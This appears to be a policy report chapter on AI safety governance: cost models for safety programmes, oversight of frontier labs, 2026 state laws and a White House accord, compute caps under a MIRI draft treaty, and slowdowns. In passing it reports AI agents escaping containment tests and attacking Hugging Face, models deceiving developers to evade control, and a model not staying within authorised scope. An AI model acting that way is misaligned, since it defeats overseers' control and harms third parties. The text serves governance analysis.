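In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, released models for comparing programmes that train safety researchers or draw people into the field. The models measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models resist inputs designed to fool them). A programme's benefit was the expected number of these years with the programme minus the expected number without it.

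| Programme | Cost | Estimated research years gained | Research years per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas, a student programme | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Competition to detect hidden faults in models | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

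The social event's estimated cost is about $35 per research year, far less than any salary. The estimate is so low because, in the model, the event changes what other people work on while their employers keep paying them. The result depends on guesses about how many people change topic and how much the change matters. One hypothetical grant in the models moves a scientist from a topic with relevance 0 to research on hidden faults, with relevance 10, so one calendar year of average work counts as ten. If the relevance were 2, the same grant would buy a fifth as much.

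Assumptions about timing matter even more. The models discount research by 20 percent for each year of delay, on the grounds that early work helps a young field grow. At that rate, one research year today is worth six in eight years' time, roughly when an undergraduate might finish a doctorate. Someone who thinks the most useful work must wait for more advanced AI might instead value research 20 percent more with each year of delay, which would make one research year today worth only 0.23 of a year in eight years' time. The two views differ by a factor of about 26 on the value of training students relative to doing research now, even if they agree on how many students become researchers.

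The Center presented these figures as a starting point for discussion. They assign no value to work by politicians or lobbyists, and they measure research without estimating how much it lowers the risk.

Gan does estimate the effect on risk, but for safety compute rather than training programmes. In his scenario, a laboratory at full speed devotes 5 percent of its compute to safety and completes a takeoff in 18 months. If the laboratory cuts services to customers by 11.5 percent over that period and uses the freed compute for safety, concentrating it early on, the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent. With an original probability of 25 percent, it falls to 14 percent. Using the compute early helps because the knowledge gained lowers the risk in every later month.

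The extra compute roughly halves the total hazard in both cases, although the first reduction in the probability of catastrophe is larger in percentage points and the second is larger in relative terms. If H is the hazard added up over the whole takeoff, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). H therefore drops from 1.39 to 0.71 when the probability falls from 75 to 51 percent, and from 0.29 to 0.15 when it falls from 25 to 14 percent. Gan took the main inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes his results as a conditional scenario built on judgments about risk.

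## What can oversight of development teams achieve?

A finished safety method protects nobody if the leading laboratories don't use it. Oversight is meant to let someone other than the developers examine their plans and, if necessary, change them. An overseer cannot make a system safe, so the value of oversight depends on how much it changes what developers do.

### The review board and its biological precedent

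The review boards that Barrett and Baum include in ASI-PATH could forbid some projects, move money from riskier work to safer work, and set guidelines on what researchers publish. Their precedent is the United States Department of Health and Human Services' review of risky biomedical research. Barrett and Baum name three weaknesses: a board may misjudge the risk, lack authority over research in other countries, or never learn of secret projects.

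An oversight board can do harm both by stopping safe projects and by approving dangerous ones. Suppose that 5 of 100 projects are dangerous, and that a board stops 80 percent of the dangerous ones but also 10 percent of the safe ones. It stops 4 dangerous projects and 9 or 10 safe ones, so fewer than a third of the projects it stops are dangerous. The fifth dangerous project goes ahead with the board's approval, which may make its developers less careful.

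An international treaty could extend a board's authority, as Barrett and Baum note, but secrecy is harder to overcome. Teams that expect to fail a review have the most reason to hide or move abroad. If nine of ten projects submit to review but the tenth carries half of the total risk, the board covers only the other half.

The biological precedent had the problem of judgement too. In January 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined a related HHS process for reviewing research that could make pandemic pathogens more dangerous. It found that HHS had not set a clear standard for when a project was "reasonably anticipated" to produce such a pathogen, so funding agencies could treat similar proposals differently. The same year, the government's biosecurity advisers concluded that the definition of research requiring review was too narrow.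 Both evaluations looked at how the process worked rather than how many accidents it prevented, so neither estimates how much it reduced risk.

The HHS review also has power over researchers because it helps decide who receives public funding. Most leading AI laboratories get their money from investors and customers, so an AI review board would need legal authority or the laboratories' consent to have similar influence.

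### How oversight changes a developer's decision

The mildest form of oversight is a company safety framework, a developer's written policy on which AI abilities it considers dangerous, how it tests for them and what it will do if it finds them. A framework lets the developer decide on precautions before a release date or a rival's progress makes them harder to take, but the developer can also rewrite it.

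A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, who must present a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for the next step. If a regulator required one before training, it could reject a weak argument and prevent a dangerous system from being built. A safety case required only before release may come too late to block the self-improvement route, because the laboratory may already be using the system in its own research.

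*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) argues that safety cases also have a gap, because they do not aim to cover every way a system could cause harm or to estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. The paper suggests that developers model the risks, independent experts audit the risk models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a system for deployment. In all five fields the paper studies, including nuclear power and aviation, safety rules combine such estimates with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers cannot yet offer these guarantees, because an AI model's inner workings come from training rather than from a design that engineers can inspect. A regulator would therefore have to accept weaker evidence for an advanced AI than for a reactor.

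An outside auditor periodically checks whether a developer does what it promised, but an evaluator embedded in the laboratory can see decisions while there is still time to change them. During eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR obtained evidence that no outsider had, but Anthropic decided how much of it the public could read. Embedded evaluators depend on the laboratory's goodwill unless they can stop a project or report freely to someone who can.

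Incident reporting helps after something has gone wrong. If one laboratory reports how its agents escaped, the others can fix the same vulnerability. Whistleblower protection makes it less risky for employees to speak up, which can expose a project that its managers have hidden from every official overseer.

Under a licensing system, a developer has to show that its work is safe and get permission before it starts. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the United States Congress, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This emergency power is weaker than licensing because the government has to recognise the danger, and do so before the takeoff has gone too far.

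Liability changes the developer's costs. Suppose a precaution costs $50 million a year and lowers the annual chance of a $1 billion accident from 10 to 4 percent. The expected saving is $60 million a year, so a developer liable for the whole accident gains by taking the precaution. A developer liable for only half saves $30 million and has no financial reason to take it. If insurance were compulsory, insurers would charge careless developers more, so those developers would pay for the risk before any accident.

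Liability can do little directly to prevent a superintelligence catastrophe, because no company can pay more than it owns and nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. It can still make developers more careful about the smaller failures that come first. According to Crowell & Moring, two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking incidents. The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was such an incident, and the precautions against another are much the same as those that would help contain a stronger system.

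### A model with four factors

The effect of oversight depends on a chain of conditions, so a simple estimate multiplies them:

share of risk removed = coverage × detection × compliance × effectiveness of the remedy

- Coverage is the share of the risk that comes from projects under oversight.
- Detection is the chance that the overseer notices the danger in such a project.
- Compliance is the chance that the developer then does what the overseer asks.
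- Effectiveness is the share of the danger that the remedy removes.

With invented values of 0.8, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7, oversight removes about 22 percent of the risk (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.224). A baseline risk of 20 percent would fall to about 15.5 percent. More than three quarters of the risk remains, even though none of the four values looks bad by itself.

| Form of oversight | Factor that it mainly raises | What can keep the gain small |
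|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | Effectiveness | The developer can weaken its own rules |
| Safety case before training | Detection | Evidence about an untrained system is thin |
| Outside audit | Detection | The auditor checks only what the rules cover |
| Embedded evaluator | Detection | The laboratory controls access and publication |
| Incident reporting | Detection, mostly in later cases | Staff have to recognise the incident first |
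| Whistleblower protection | Detection, and coverage of hidden projects | Few employees may know of the danger |
| Licensing | Coverage and compliance | Projects abroad or in secret need no licence |
| Liability and insurance | Compliance | The largest losses exceed anyone's ability to pay |

Detection is the lowest factor in the example, so raising it helps most. If detection rises from 0.5 to 0.7, oversight removes 31 percent of the risk. Oversight removes 28 percent if coverage or compliance rises by 0.2 instead, and 29 percent if the remedy factor does. Two weak sources of information can produce much of the gain from better detection. If auditors notice half of the dangers and whistleblowers independently report 30 percent, together they miss 0.5 × 0.7 = 35 percent. Detection is then 0.65, and oversight removes 29 percent of the risk.

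Safety measures that act on separate factors in ASI-PATH overlap, but improvements within the chain of oversight reinforce each other. If each of the four factors in the chain were raised by 0.1 separately, the gains in the share removed would sum to 13 percentage points, but raising all four together adds more than 16. For example, audits and regulatory powers are worth more together because the regulator can act on what the audits find.

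### The rules at the end of 2026

| Rule | State in December 2026 | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 | Documentation; risk assessment and incident reports for the most capable models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Public safety framework, whistleblower protection, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation |
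| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Public safety framework, registration, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed on 6 July 2026; some duties start in 2027, most in 2028 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit | $3 million |
| White House accord | Signed on 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, an internal team, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

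The European law gives its regulator, the European Commission, the widest powers. The Commission can demand information from the provider of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and order the provider to restrict it or withdraw it from the market. Touzet and colleagues note that a code of practice under the law also calls for signatories to model systemic risks.

The three American states rely mainly on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes a new state office for overseeing large laboratories and a research centre at Binghamton University that will help review their safety frameworks. The state's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). In Illinois, developers must file disclosure statements from January 2027, and may not make materially false statements about catastrophic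 risk or their compliance. Requirements for audits, incident reports and whistleblower channels follow a year later, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. Illinois is the first state to require independent audits.

Two provisions are directly relevant to AI that improves AI. New York requires large developers to submit summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, currently every quarter. Illinois requires large developers to explain in their frameworks how they review the risks before using a model extensively inside the company, and how they manage the risk that a model could get around oversight, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*.

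Hunton also describes an unusual duty in the Illinois law, which requires a developer to report a model that deceives it to evade control if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophic harm. Deception inside a controlled test does not count. The known containment failures of 2026 began in tests, so whether the duty covers such failures will depend on whether a test that reaches real systems still counts as controlled. The 72-hour limit also starts only when the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. OpenAI's staff received an alert in June 2026 and decided that the evaluation could continue, so a similar duty might not have led the company to notify the authorities before the attack in July.

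The White House accord has no legal force. Mascellino's (2026) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Donald Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised to monitor their models during both training and deployment, and to ensure that the models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways. The signed text, quoted in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, adds that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own.

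On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have a board committee review their compliance by the January deadline, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Whether the companies meet the first deadline will be an early sign of how seriously they take the accord, although a company could hire an auditor and still restrict what the auditor may see.

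Congress could still change the state rules. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would have required audits and incident reports nationally, but barred states from adding "new substantive obligations" on these subjects. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, released a summary of a new version that would let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that the new version would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, but that the bill's Republican co-author had not agreed to the changes.

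Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* interprets the American state laws as applying to any frontier developer whose models people in those states can use, even developers based elsewhere. This partly solves the problem of jurisdiction, because few large companies want to give up American customers. It does not help with a foreign laboratory that keeps its most advanced system to itself.

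The state penalties are small. The heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million, or about $1.4 million a day. At that revenue, New York's maximum fine for a first violation is less than one day's revenue, and the $3 million maximum is about two days'. The European maximum is at least eleven days' revenue for a company of any size. If the chance of being caught is one half, the expected cost of a $3 million fine is $1.5 million, which could not by itself persuade a large laboratory to delay an important model by a week.

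### Do developers keep to their own rules?

Fines matter less if laboratories follow their own policies willingly, and the record on this is mixed. Anthropic used to promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. In February 2026 it dropped the promise and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported. If a laboratory without a lead pauses, a less careful rival may overtake it, so the new policy is not unreasonable for a company acting alone. But it removes the commitment to pause in a close race, when the pressure to skip precautions is greatest.

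OpenAI did the opposite in September. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for public release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. This is evidence that a laboratory will sometimes accept a commercial loss because of its own test results. But the evidence concerns only the release, and a company can shelve a product while still using the model in its research.

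Neither case is a good guide to how often developers comply. Anthropic changed a rule without being caught breaking it, and later in the year it postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, although the old promise no longer applied. OpenAI held back a model two months after its agents had attacked another company, when another failure would have been especially embarrassing. It had earlier failed to give its safety team the computing power it had promised. The two decisions fit a pattern in which laboratories follow safety rules when the burden is tolerable and abandon them when a rival would gain too much.

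That pattern would lower the estimate from the four-factor model. Suppose developers comply 90 percent of the time when they are well ahead and 40 percent of the time in close races, and three quarters of the risk arises in close races. Average compliance is then 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525 instead of 0.8, and oversight removes 15 percent of the risk instead of 22 percent.

Disclosure laws would not have stopped Anthropic from changing its policy. The Illinois law, for example, lets a developer rewrite its framework as long as it publishes material changes within 30 days. The law makes it harder to ignore a framework that is still in place, because it prohibits false statements about compliance. Such laws could therefore make developers keep their promises more reliably but also encourage them to promise less. A legal minimum for all developers would reduce that incentive, because no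 developer would fall behind its rivals by meeting it.

### Capture, box-ticking and the burden on small developers

Regulators and auditors may come to serve the companies they are supposed to check, which is called capture. Developers know more about their systems than any official does, they can offer officials better-paid jobs, and a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can replace one who finds too much. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois law, which a suspicious reader could take as a sign that it requires little of them. On the day the Illinois House passed it, OpenAI published a governance framework designed to fit the three states' laws, according to Mondaq.

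The Illinois law offers some protection against capture. Auditors must be independent, developers must publish redacted summaries of the reports, and the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General also receive them, so an auditor who overlooks a serious fault risks exposure by someone the developer does not pay. The White House accord has no equivalent protection, since its auditors report to a committee of the company's board.

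Oversight could also turn into box-ticking, with developers producing documents and auditors confirming that they exist. In *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, Schweikert (2026) reports that TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, told Illinois legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large international accounting firms could already do the work.

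Didech's answer covers only part of the problem, because the Illinois audit measures compliance with a framework that the developer wrote. An accounting firm can check whether a laboratory ran the tests in its framework, but a laboratory with a weak framework could pass easily. Nobody yet has a test that would show whether a much more capable system will stay under control. Legislators could link the audits to common standards as these develop. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, defends disclosure as a first step, arguing that the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Published frameworks would at least let outsiders compare laboratories and see which tests a company has left out.

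Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, argued that differing state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses and could lead some services to leave certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center replied that Congress could set a common standard by matching the strongest state protections instead of abolishing them.

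The objection is currently weak against the frontier laws. They apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the revenue threshold exempts smaller developers from the heaviest duties, including the Illinois audits. A developer with less revenue that trains such a model in New York would still have to publish a basic report and disclose critical incidents. That seems a modest demand, because a small company with a very capable model can cause the same catastrophe as a large one. The exemption from audits is harder to justify on safety grounds. If advanced training becomes cheap enough for small firms, the revenue threshold will lower coverage, the first factor in the model, unless legislators revise the threshold.

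## What can restrictions on compute achieve?

Governments could control AI development through its hardware, because overseers can examine only the projects they know about, and a data centre is harder to hide than a research plan. Withholding chips could stop even a project whose developers refuse to cooperate.

### Why hardware is easier to control than ideas

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, name four properties that set compute apart from data, algorithms and trained models:

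- **Detectable:** large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- **Excludable:** a supplier can refuse to sell a chip, whereas anyone who obtains an algorithm can copy it.
- **Quantifiable:** inspectors can count chips and the operations they perform.
- **Concentrated in supply:** Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of their main processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

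*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares AI chips to uranium, which governments could control to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The comparison weakens over time because developers keep learning to build equally capable systems with fewer chips. Small sites are also harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centres with 10,000 advanced chips, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect serious difficulty below 100.

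Compute is only a proxy for how dangerous a system is. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what systems can do, but nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it.

### What each instrument would change

| Instrument | Whether anyone builds superintelligence | When | Who is likely to build it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting threshold | No direct effect | No direct effect | No direct effect, but governments learn who is close |
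| Chip registry | No direct effect | No direct effect | Secret projects become less likely to succeed |
| Licence for large training runs | Less likely if the regulator refuses dangerous runs | Later | Developers that can meet the conditions |
| Cap on training compute | Less likely while the cap holds | Later | Anyone outside the cap, if it is not universal |
| Export controls | Little effect | Later in the target country | Developers in the exporting countries and their allies |
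| Checks by cloud companies | Little effect | Later for suspicious customers | Developers with their own hardware |
| Tax on compute | Little effect | Somewhat later | The richest developers |

Reporting thresholds and registries give regulators the information they need to use the other instruments. A regulator cannot refuse a licence for a training run it does not know about, and a cap is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are.

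Licences and caps can both be enforced through hardware. Sastry and colleagues mention multiparty control, which requires more than one party to consent to a risky training run, and physical limits on the connections between chips. Training requires much faster connections than running a finished model, so chips with slow connections could still run models for customers but would be poor at training.

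Cloud companies can check who their customers are and stop unapproved ones from doing large training runs. This protects against outsiders who rent hardware, but not against a laboratory that owns its data centres.

A tax would slow everyone a little. If it led laboratories to use 20 percent less compute for research, and the pace of research rises with the square root of compute, research would slow by only 11 percent. The revenue might matter more than the delay. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

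### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed proposal for a cap is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development. The MIRI draft adds specific numbers and procedures. It measures training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations a chip performs.

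| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with all code and data; written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

The limit of 10²⁴ is a hundredth of the 10²⁶ threshold in the American state laws. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10²⁴ limit. People could keep using those models, and a technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

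Each country would have 120 days to move every group of chips with a combined computing capacity greater than that of 16 H100s into declared facilities. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing capacity, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Governments would update their chip registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre.

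Verification would begin with on-site inspectors, because Scher and colleagues do not trust current remote monitoring. The inspectors could use tamper-proof cameras, measure power consumption, and rerun declared work to check that it was reported accurately. If they could not rule out prohibited training, the owner would have to turn the chips off.

For undeclared sites, the draft relies on intelligence services, whistleblowers and inspections at 24 hours' notice. A council must approve these inspections by consensus, and its initial members are the United States and China, so either country could block an inspection of itself. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but it would also give a secret project more time.

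The draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI cheaper to train or help developers avoid detection. Officials would interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff. Against a country that persists in building superintelligence, the draft permits sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes.

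The agreement has no end date. A country may leave with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It could still be a target for strikes after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that after North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, sanctions did not stop its nuclear programme. Possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include years of success in solving alignment problems and expert consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence.

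In November 2025, Scher and colleagues believed the agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it then, although they saw no political will to do so. They focused on training partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable of substantially advancing AI research, a premise that has since weakened. A year later, Anthropic rated Claude as leading about a quarter of the company's AI research and development. If existing models can help build a superintelligence, inspectors must also check what people use them for.

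Controlling a dangerous model is much harder once it has been trained. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Governments also could not easily prove to each other that they had deleted every copy. Barnett, who helped write the MIRI draft, therefore argues for acting before anyone trains such a model. He considers the spread of untracked chips difficult to reverse and the spread of better algorithms almost impossible. So a government still undecided about a cap would have reason to start tracking chips now.

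### How better algorithms erode a cap

A cap limits the number of operations, but developers learn to achieve more with each one. If training becomes *g* times as efficient every year, then after *t* years developers under a cap of *C* operations can achieve what would have taken *C* × *g*ᵗ operations at the start. This product is the effective compute, and it grows tenfold every ln 10 ÷ ln *g* years.

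| Efficiency gain per year | Years until the cap permits 10 times the effective compute | Years until it permits 100 times | Operations needed after five years to match a 10²⁴ run today | Time that 16 H100s need for that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 4 × 10²¹ | 3 days |
| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1 × 10²⁰ | 2 hours |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1 × 10¹⁸ | 1 minute |

The largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, 16 H100s, would need about two years today for a run of 10²⁴ operations. After five years of unrestricted research, even at the slowest rate in the table, the same cluster could do the equivalent in three days.

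The rate of 3 comes from a 2024 study by Ho and co-authors, which Scher and colleagues rely on. At that rate, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60, a range that includes the table's other two rates. At 60, the cap would permit ten times the effective compute in less than seven months.

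The uncertainty comes partly from how researchers measure algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) checks its estimates by looking for later models that match an earlier model's abilities with less compute, but it has too little data to establish whether the rate of progress depends on the scale of training. Such comparisons also cover only existing abilities, so they can't show how much compute a superintelligence would need.

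Progress is uneven too. Ho and co-authors estimated that a single invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut the number of operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to almost two years of progress at the average rate. Inspectors might have had little warning of it.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways around a training cap. A developer can let a finished model compute for longer on each question, train a small model to imitate a large one, or adapt an existing model with further training. Adapting a model typically takes less than 1 percent of the compute used to create it. The MIRI draft limits such training to 10²³ operations, but most adaptations of a model that took 10²⁵ operations to create would stay below that limit.

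Regulators can respond by lowering the cap. The European Commission can already change the compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act without the full parliament's approval, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could immediately change a threshold for 30 days. But each reduction requires inspectors to find smaller clusters, and eventually they would have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and consider it morally undesirable.

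This is why their draft also restricts research. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) finds that only very tight limits on compute would dramatically slow the discovery of better algorithms, so a compute cap without a research ban gains a few years at most, and possibly much less.

### How growing compute shortens the time to respond

Even if algorithms stopped improving, more chips would make an agreement harder to enforce. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that pause AI development while their compute doubles every six months. One country is six months behind the other. If it secretly resumes work on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it starts later, it has more chips and needs less time to catch up.

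| Month in which secret work starts | Months needed to catch up | Chance per month of discovery needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2% |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.5% |
| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4% |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7% |

The last column follows from the value each government places on the possible outcomes. Gan assigns 2.5 to mutual restraint, 3.2 to cheating without a response and 1.0 to an open race. If *p* is the chance that the leader discovers the cheating in time and resumes the race, cheating is worth 1.0 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*). This equals 2.5, the value of restraint, when *p* is about 32 percent. The less time the follower needs to catch up, the more intensive the monitoring must be to give the leader that chance of discovering the cheating in time.

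Monitoring costs money, and in Gan's example neither country will pay for a monthly chance of discovery above about 5.6 percent. The agreement therefore becomes unsustainable after 18.9 months. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the agreement lasts 10.9 months. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement lasts at least 31.8 months, but if it costs twice as much, the countries never reach one. They also never reach an agreement at the original monitoring cost if the follower has as much compute as the leader.

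These dates are not forecasts, because Gan chose the values of restraint, cheating and racing without evidence. The model also treats passing the paused leader as a decisive gain, although in the example the leader would still finish first after resuming work. A 32 percent chance of discovery deters only a government that makes the same calculation, and one that cheated anyway would escape discovery 68 percent of the time.

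Whatever the exact values, a lead of the same size provides less time to respond when the follower has more chips. The MIRI draft allows the council to limit annual chip production to what is needed to replace old chips and support modest growth. In Gan's model, the time to respond shrinks because compute grows, so such a limit would address the problem directly.

A related objection is that a cap could create a hardware overhang. If the cap stops large training runs while factories keep making chips, developers could use the whole stock at once when the cap ends. On Gan's assumptions, a three-year pause would multiply compute by 64 and make research eight times as fast at the same level of AI capability, which would make a fast takeoff more likely.

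The size of the overhang depends on how much the restriction slows chip production. If the stock doubled only every two years, research after three years would be 1.7 times as fast instead of eight times as fast. Laboratories might order fewer chips if they could not train larger models, but demand from customers who use existing models could keep production high. Governments could reduce the remaining danger by raising the cap in steps.

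Scher and colleagues considered the more drastic option of destroying the chips and shutting down production. A country that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild. They rejected this option because people would lose today's AI systems and because they think inspectors can monitor the chips instead.

### What export controls show

Governments have more practical experience with export controls than with any other form of compute restriction. For several years, the United States has restricted sales of AI chips and chip-making equipment to dozens of countries, including China. But sales figures alone do not show how much compute a country has. Barnett warns that smuggled chips may be missing from the supply-chain and financial records investigators would use to trace them. China also makes some AI chips itself.

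Another measure is how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, but it is hard to interpret because nobody knows how large the gap would be without the controls. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months after an American pause. A small gap could mean that the controls leak, or that Chinese developers learn quickly from American research. In Gan's model, 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. This figure follows from his assumptions, not from measurement, but it illustrates why a shortage of chips might have a limited effect.

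Even a large change in the gap would affect the risk of catastrophe only indirectly, because export controls do not prevent the leading country from building an unsafe superintelligence. They help only if its developers use the extra time to be more careful. Gan estimates the effect of restrictions that slow the follower's own research by a quarter. If the leader pauses for 12 months, the restrictions lower the probability of catastrophe from 29 to 28 percent. If the leader also extends its pause by the month and a half it has gained, the probability falls to 24 percent.

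Controls could also undermine later agreements. Sastry and colleagues warn that controls encourage the target country to build a separate supply chain. Inspectors would then have more factories to monitor, and the exporting countries would lose some of their influence.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a different use of chip controls, keeping chips away from terrorists and small hostile states. They would track shipments and inventories and equip chips to report their location. Keeping chips from these actors seems easier than holding back a superpower, and the same records would help enforce a cap.

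### Hidden training, privacy and power

A developer could evade a cap by dividing a training run among many small sites. At 2025 prices, 24 clusters of 16 H100s would cost about $12 million and could together perform 10²⁴ operations in a month, if the distance between them didn't slow the run. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take a year on 200 such clusters, with chips costing about $100 million. The MIRI draft treats chips as a single cluster if they work together, so dividing a run this way would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover it.

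*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends whistleblowing, chip tracking, forensic accounting, and limits on the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Barnett adds that internet providers could look for unusual data traffic, although a skilled adversary might disguise it. Chip tracking seems the most promising of these measures against the larger run, because a buyer would have to obtain 3,200 advanced chips unnoticed. The smaller run needs only 384 chips, and a developer could achieve more with that many as algorithms improve.

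Monitoring on this scale could expose private data, trade secrets and military information. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small amounts of compute and using technology that verifies what chips are doing without revealing the data. The MIRI draft exempts nearly all hardware owned by individuals and forbids inspectors to take data out of a training facility. These precautions answer much of the objection to inspecting chips, but not the objection to interviewing researchers and tracking their employment, which would restrict people rather than machines. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at military data centres, which would give a government that wanted to cheat an obvious place to do it.

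Restrictions can also concentrate power among those who are exempt. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, assuming it obeyed anyone. Their argument is strongest for a ban that binds every country, since nobody would then have a superintelligence to misuse. It is weaker for licences and export controls, which let some developers continue while holding back their competitors. Whoever decides on the exemptions then also influences who could gain a decisive strategic advantage.

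## What can slowing or stopping frontier development achieve?

A cap on compute is one way to enforce a slowdown, but a slowdown is worth enforcing only if it leaves people safer. Whether it does depends on what researchers learn in the added time and whether rivals slow down too.

### Danger from waiting and danger from advancing

In 2014 Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk comes from having a system of a given ability in the world, and it accumulates over time because each month gives the system more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step risk comes from moving to a more capable system whose properties nobody yet knows, so it accumulates with each gain in ability, however long the gain takes.

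A slowdown spreads the same gains over more months, so by itself it adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. Suppose the advance to superintelligence carries a total step hazard of 0.6, and the systems in use add a state hazard of 0.02 a month. As before, a total hazard of H gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−H).

| Length of the advance | What safety research achieves in the added year | Total hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
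|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | No added year | 0.96 | 62% |
| 30 months | Nothing | 1.20 | 70% |
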